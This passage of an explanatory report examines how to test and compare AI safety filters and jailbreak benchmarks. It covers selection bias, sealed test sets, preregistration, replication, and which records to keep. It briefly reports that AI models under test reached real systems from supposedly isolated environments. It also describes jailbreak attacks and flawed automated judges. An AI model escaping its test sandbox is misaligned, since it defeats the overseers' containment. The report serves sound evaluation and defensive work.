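The team can search the training data for exact or near copies of benchmark items and report the comparison with and without the items it finds there. This search can miss disguised copies, so a safer method is to split the original requests between training and test before anyone makes variants of them. All versions of a request are then used only for training or only for the test.

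### Tuning on one benchmark

Even without leakage, a team can fit its filter to a benchmark by repeatedly adjusting the settings and checking the score. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) automated this process for a small open model. The study tested 48 configurations, combining four optional safety instructions with three filter modes, on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts. An optimiser then ran 24 more trials using only ten prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir scored its best five configurations on all 50 prompts in each set.

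The study doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for the final result. The optimiser's best configuration performed about as well as the best of the 48, which supports the claim that the optimiser searches efficiently. But both results came from the same prompts, so they don't show that either configuration would do well on other prompts.

With so few prompts, noise could easily affect which configuration ranked first. One prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points in a set of 50 and by ten points in a set of ten. The success rate of malware requests appeared to fall from 48% to 38% when the filter replaced answers with a harm score of at least 0.8, but only to 44% when it replaced answers scoring at least 0.5. On the same answers, the lower threshold would replace everything the higher one did, and more. The higher threshold therefore almost certainly looked better because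 the model wrote different answers in each run.

Abdulkadir also concludes that combining instructions with a filter gives better results on benign prompts than a filter alone. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier marked 22% of the final answers to benign prompts as harmful, both with none of the instructions and with all four. One combination of three instructions reached 16%, but that is a difference of three prompts. If several configurations were equally good, the best of them would lead by roughly that much by chance.

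The choice of judge may have distorted the results more than noise did, because the classifier that filtered the answers also determined whether an attack had succeeded. With the filter's threshold at 0.5, the measured success rate for jailbreaks was still 90%. If the judge used the same cut-off, the filter had already replaced every answer that the judge would have scored as harmful, so the attacks counted as successes must have ended in refusals. The classifier reads the prompt together with the answer, and may have scored these exchanges as harmful because of the prompt. An optimiser that used this judge would be searching for refusals that the judge scores as harmless.

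Abdulkadir presents the work as a small proof of concept and acknowledges the wide confidence intervals and the bias from using one classifier for both jobs. The search is a reasonable way to find promising configurations, but someone would have to test the winner on new prompts with a different judge to learn how good it is.

### Sealing the final test

The best protection against selection bias is a sealed set, a part of the benchmark that nobody uses while developing or choosing a candidate. The team tunes freely on the other items, picks one candidate, and compares it with the live filter once on the sealed set. The measured gain is then free of selection bias, however many candidates the team tried.

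The sealed set has to be large enough to detect the gain on its own. If the team split the invented benchmark of 1,000 harmful items in half, the standard error would rise from 1.04 points on the full set to 1.47 on the 500 sealed items, and the test would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a true gain of three points. An 80% chance would again require about 950 sealed items, in addition to those for development. A team that can't collect enough items for both could use rotating parts, as in BRIDGE, to choose among candidates, and save its new items for the final test.

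Each use of the sealed set weakens it. If a candidate fails and the team adjusts it and tries again, the team has started tuning to the set. The team should therefore limit the number of uses in advance and divide the significance level among them. With four uses, each test would have a one-sided level of about 0.6% instead of 2.5%, which raises the smallest passing gain from 2.0 to 2.6 points. It also helps if someone outside the development team holds the set and reports only a pass or a fail, because developers can learn much more about what to change from exact scores and lists of missed items. After the last allowed use, the team can add the items to the development data and has to collect new ones.

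Even with a sealed set, the team can still choose its analysis after seeing the results. It could change the false-positive rate at which it compares recall, drop an inconvenient category, or switch to another version of McNemar's test. With enough such choices, even a single candidate can produce a false gain. The remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the analysis before the run. The plan should name both filters and their settings, the items, the matched false-positive rate, the margin, the way of grouping related items, the statistical test and the rule for a pass. Other analyses are still worth doing if the report labels them as exploratory, as in the drift study, where this label applies to comparisons added after the data were seen.

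Sunaryono calculated a hash of each plan file before the run so that the plans could be checked later. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. No outside registry holds these hashes, so readers have to trust the recorded times. A team that wanted stronger evidence could send its hashes to another organisation before the test.

Preregistration doesn't stop a team from trying again after a failure, but it can make the earlier attempt visible. Sunaryono's first clinical run failed one of its criteria. A second run on the same tasks, with a different main measure and a new plan, passed. The preprint reports both runs, so readers know that the clinical result of zero false improvements came from a second attempt. Sunaryono describes it as a re-test, not independent confirmation.

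## Why a gain that cannot be reproduced should be distrusted

Sunaryono's distinction between a re-test and independent confirmation matters because people call a result "reproducible" after very different checks. The same team may repeat its own run. Another team may reproduce the result from the written record, using the same benchmark. Or someone may replicate the gain, which means finding it again on fresh items. Each check rules out different explanations for an apparent gain:

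| Check | What changes | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat by the same team | Only the run | Noise between runs | Mistakes in the set-up, which the team makes again |
| Reproduction by another team | The people, the computers and often the code | Unrecorded settings and many coding mistakes | Selection, lucky items and memorised items |
| Replication on fresh items | The items | Selection, lucky items and memorised items | Flaws that both tests share |

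Repeating the same comparison is the easiest check to pass. If both filters are deterministic, a team could rerun the hypothetical three-point comparison a hundred times and get a three-point gain each time, whether or not the candidate filter is better.

Reproduction is harder, because another team has to get the number from what the first team wrote down, but software can reproduce a lucky result as exactly as a sound one. The program that Sunaryono published with BRIDGE reproduces every stored result from 15 runs. This is good evidence that the numbers follow from the data and the code, but not that the same gains would appear on other data.

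Replication tests whether a gain holds on new data, but it can repeat a flaw in the design. If the candidate filter's apparent gain comes from a lower threshold, it will have higher recall on every fresh set too, so the second test also has to compare the filters at the same false-positive rate. If a replication fails, someone still needs to try to reproduce the first result on the original items to find out whether it was a mistake or the new items are different.

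### How much a single pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence that a candidate filter is better only if better filters pass much more often than filters that are no better. Selection and the other causes of false gains weaken this evidence by allowing many filters that are no better to pass. A second test on fresh items can usually distinguish a real gain from a lucky one, because a real gain is much more likely to appear again. If nobody can run a second test, the gain deserves only as much confidence as the first test supports.

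Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. With s for the share of proposed changes that are real improvements:

Chance that a pass is real = (s × power) / (s × power + (1 − s) × false-pass rate)

In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 changes to its filter, and 1 in 10 is a real improvement. The tests have 80% power and a false-pass rate of 2.5%, so 80 of the 100 real improvements pass, along with about 22 of the 900 other changes. About 78% of the changes that pass are therefore real improvements.

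Suppose that each change is the best of 20 candidates, judged on the same data used to choose it. As calculated earlier, the false-pass rate can then reach 40%. At that rate, the 80 real improvements still pass, but so do 360 changes that are no better, so only 18% of the changes that pass are real improvements.

The company then tests all 440 of these changes once more, on fresh items and at the original 2.5% level:

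| Result on fresh items (invented) | Real improvements | No better | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Fail | 16 | 351 | 4% |

"Cannot be reproduced" may mean that someone tried and failed, or that nobody is able to try. In this example, a failed attempt lowers the chance that the gain is real from 18% to 4%. If nobody can try, the chance stays at 18%. It also stays at 18% if the test is repeated on the same items and the filters are deterministic, because real and false gains would both pass again.

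The calculation assumes that a change is either a real improvement or no better, and that selection doesn't help real improvements pass. In practice selection would help them, but even if all 100 real improvements passed the first test, they would make up only 22% of the passes.

The least certain number is the share of changes that are real improvements. The results for other shares are:

| Real improvements among all changes (invented) | After one clean pass | After one pass with selection | Then passes on fresh items | Then fails on fresh items |
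|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 2% | 39% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 18% | 88% | 4% |
| 1 in 3 | 94% | 50% | 97% | 17% |

A team with a mature filter is probably nearer the top of the table than it assumes. At 1 in 100, the gain is still more likely to be false than real even after a successful replication.

The 88% also holds only if the two tests make independent errors. If a quarter of the 360 false gains came from a flaw that the second test shared, such as an unmatched threshold, all 90 would pass again. Only about 40% of the gains that passed both tests would then be real. A replication is therefore much more convincing if another team designs it.

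### Published results that changed on checking

Cochran's preregistered study, described earlier, is a well-documented case of a result that only partly held up, though it concerns math problems and not safety filters. Zhao's original study claimed that a language model's answer is more likely to be right if its uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning, and that the total size of the fall doesn't predict whether the answer is right. Zhao tested the first claim on two full test sets and with a second model, but the second claim on only 300 problems, with one model and one random seed.

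The first claim held up with Zhao's main model. Answers whose uncertainty fell at every step were right more often by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, compared with 11.5 and 33.3 in the original. The second claim, that the total fall in uncertainty is not correlated with a right answer, held on GSM8K, where the correlation was −0.02, but not on MATH-500, where it was 0.41. Only two of the eight combinations of model and test set stayed within the limit of 0.10 that Cochran had set in advance. Zhao's result was probably correct under the original test conditions but does not hold in general.

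Results in the original paper had already given reason for caution. Its first estimate for the claim that survived was 21.9 points, but three more runs on the same 300 problems with different seeds gave 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points.

Cochran couldn't copy the original exactly because Zhao had published neither the code nor the text of the system prompt. The two studies differed in seven known settings, including how randomly the model chose its words, and these differences may explain some of the disagreement. Checks like this seem to be rare. When Cochran searched in September 2026, six papers cited Zhao's and none had repeated the study, although the method is cheap enough for companies to adopt before anyone has checked it.

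*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks on language models from the papers that describe them. The average success rate of the rebuilt attacks differed from the reported average by only 0.3 percentage points. Individual results differed by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and two fell more than 10 points short. The rebuilt versions weren't exact copies, and the largest increase came partly from better handling of failed attempts, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. But if two filters' scores came from separate publications with discrepancies of this size, a three-point lead would be very weak evidence that one filter was better.

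A result can also be reproducible and still be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three models and scored the answers with different automated judges. One judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. By that rule, attacks that translate a request into a less common language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96%. Another judge, a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted only 4 successes, or 2.7%.

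Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from one of the three models and found that 31 were the request translated back into English. Rerunning the test with the list of phrases would probably give about 96% again. They caution that when judges disagree, only independent labels for each answer could show which one is wrong. For this attack, though, reading the answers leaves little doubt that the higher figure is misleading.

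### Why a false gain in recall can last

Teams usually discover mistakes about false positives because the people affected notice them. Suppose a new filter's false-positive rate is 0.2 percentage points higher than its test suggested. In the invented service, the filter wrongly blocks 20,000 more requests a day than expected, and if users complain about 1 in 1,000 of them, the company gets 20 more complaints a day. The team can also measure the rate almost exactly on live traffic.

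A mistake about recall produces no such signal. Suppose the team replaces a filter that catches 82% of harmful requests with one that it believes catches 85% but really catches 80%. The service now misses 200 harmful requests a day instead of 180, and the people who sent them have no reason to report it.

Companies therefore have to search for misses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and by October 2026 it had also built an automated red-teaming system intended to find at least as much as the hundreds of people in that program. Such searches are valuable for finding individual ways past a filter, but they would not reveal that its recall is 80% when the team believes it is 85%.

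A false gain does further damage when the new filter becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Sunaryono notes that work on medical devices has a name for this, bio-creep, which is the slow decline that can follow when regulators approve one change after another. A filter team could get the same result if it always tested 20 candidates and accepted the best one whenever it scored higher than the live filter. Suppose every candidate in each of five rounds is really one point worse than the filter it would replace. With the standard error used earlier, luck adds about 1.9 points to the best score, so each release appears to gain about 0.9 points:

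| After five releases (invented) | Recall |
|---|---|
| First filter | 82% |
| Latest filter, according to the reported gains | 86.5% |
| Latest filter, in reality | 77% |

Every comparison in this series could be honestly run and correctly calculated. The team can detect the decline by running a frozen copy of an old filter alongside the other two in every test on fresh items. If 11% of the items are discordant, about 340 harmful items would be enough to detect a five-point fall.

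### When a real gain fails the repeat

A repeat test can also be wrong, which is the most obvious objection to distrusting unrepeated gains. Even with 80% power, a repeat misses one real improvement in five. If the second test has only 300 harmful items instead of 950, its power to detect a true gain of three points falls to about 35%, so it would miss most real improvements of that size. In the invented example, failing this smaller test would lower the chance that the gain is real only from 18% to about 13%.

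The remedy is to report the second gain with its interval, not just as a pass or a fail. If the 300 items show a gain of 1.5 points, the 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 5.2. That range includes both zero and the original three points, so the repeat neither confirms nor contradicts the first result. In an extreme case, one of Cochran's eight combinations, only about three of 500 answers had uncertainty that fell at every step, and the interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −26 to 78 points. Cochran rightly treats this as a lack of power, not as evidence that the effect is absent.

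Intervals alone don't determine which filter to use, and a team that likes its candidate can dismiss every failed repeat as too small. The team should therefore set the size of the repeat before running it, and keep the live filter if the result is still unclear.

### When the system has changed or the items are dangerous

Another team may be unable to rerun the test because a remote filter has since changed or disappeared. If the first team saved every answer, score and verdict, others can still redo the statistics, correct the labels and try a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues likewise say that judges can be compared fairly only if they score the same saved answers.

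Nobody can tell from stored outputs how the old filter would handle new items, so replicating the gain requires the filter itself. A company that owns both filters can archive them. A customer who rents a filter from another company usually can't, and should treat an old result as describing only the period when it was measured.

Some benchmark items, such as working jailbreaks and detailed questions about weapons, are too dangerous to publish. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it doesn't make the gain any more likely to be real. The team can still publish the benign items, along with a hash of each secret item to show that nobody has changed the set. It should add a random secret code to each item before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short item and check the guess against the hash.

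For the rest, an outside evaluator can hold the items, run both filters and publish only the counts in the paired tables. This kind of access has precedents. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its assessments.

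When a gain cannot be reproduced, readers have to trust the evaluator because they cannot check the result themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. Their tests can also be faulty. In 2026, AI models under test at several companies reached real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. The evaluation company Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single faulty scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" of the version and configuration that ran, so that if someone finds a fault months later, the evaluator can tell each customer whether it affected their test.

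### When a fix cannot wait

A company that learns of a working jailbreak may need to block it the same day. In June, for example, Anthropic introduced a cybersecurity classifier to stop one reported technique. A full comparison with fresh items could take weeks, and attackers could use the technique in the meantime.

The Bayesian calculation concerns only what to believe, so it can still make sense to release a fix on weak evidence in an emergency. The team can release the fix provisionally, keep the old filter running in the background, and set a date by which the fix must pass a proper test or be removed. It should store the record from the start, since that takes little time.

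Provisional release has two weaknesses. Rolling back restores the old filter but doesn't undo harm from requests that the new one missed, and it may bring back the problem that the change fixed. Provisional changes also tend to become permanent, especially when the main risk is lower recall and nobody complains. The rollback therefore needs to happen automatically at the deadline unless someone with authority extends the deadline.

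### What the record should contain

Most of these remedies depend on what the team saved. A record complete enough for others to repeat the comparison would contain the following:

| What to save | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| An identifier and a hash for every item, with its label and the request it came from | Confirm that they have the same items, and group related ones |
| Both filters' versions, thresholds, templates and preprocessing | Run the same two filters |
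| Each filter's score and verdict on every item | Redo the paired test and match the false-positive rates |
| The judge's version, its instructions and the answers it read | Judge the same answers again |
| Random seeds, software versions and hardware | Tell noise from a real discrepancy |
| The number of candidates tried, including those dropped | Allow for selection |
| The analysis code and the dated plan | Check the arithmetic and any departure from the plan |

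Storing both filters' verdicts on the invented benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 5,000 benign items takes only 12,000 rows. These verdicts are the most useful part of the record, and Cochran's correction relied on similar stored results.

A seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. Recording the seed is necessary to reproduce a result but may not be enough, because rounding differs between processors. Nguyen and colleagues asked a model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and their main settings include a fixed seed of 0. That would normally make all 100 answers to a request identical, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know how the seed changed between calls.

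The record should also include the number of attempts, because more attempts make at least one success more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one. Without any jailbreak, half of the 50 requests produced at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts, according to the stricter of two judges.

Mozilla.ai has built part of such a record into any-guardrail, its software library for running safety filters. As *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains, the library treats two scores as comparable only if five things match:

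- the revision of the dataset
- the way its labels map to "harmful" and "benign"
- the metric
- the rule for setting the threshold
- the test software

The threshold rule prevents the common mistake of comparing an F1 score at a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the highest F1 score that any threshold could give. Each score also comes with its source, and with a warning if the filter was trained on the test data. The documentation's example, an F1 of 0.91 for a filter from the company deepset, has that warning.

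These fields would prevent many unfair comparisons, and the software enforces them automatically. But they describe total scores, which can't support a paired test. The example entry also has no field for the filter's version, the verdict on each item, or the number of candidates behind the score. The fields are therefore a good minimum for a public ranking, but they aren't enough for deciding whether to replace a live filter.

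Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes broader recommendations about how to design, run and report tests of a model's behaviour, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company wants developers to check automated judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. The company also recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, a standard that its own August announcement about its biology filter did not fully meet.

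Some of the advice makes exact reproduction harder. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic favours tests in which one AI model plays the user and reacts to the other model's answers. This is more realistic, since people often lead up to a harmful request gradually, but the conversation may develop differently each time. To compare two filters on the same conversations, a team can generate them once with no filter in place and then run both filters on the stored text, although this leaves out the simulated user's reaction to being blocked.

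Ryan lists three steps that Anthropic wants developers to put first: define the measurement before testing, validate the judge and report uncertainty. None of them covers the number of candidates tried, although in the invented example that number determined whether a pass was real 78% or 18% of the time. It is also the easiest part of the record to leave out, because outsiders can't see discarded candidates. The test software should log every benchmark run automatically, so the count doesn't depend on the developers' memory.
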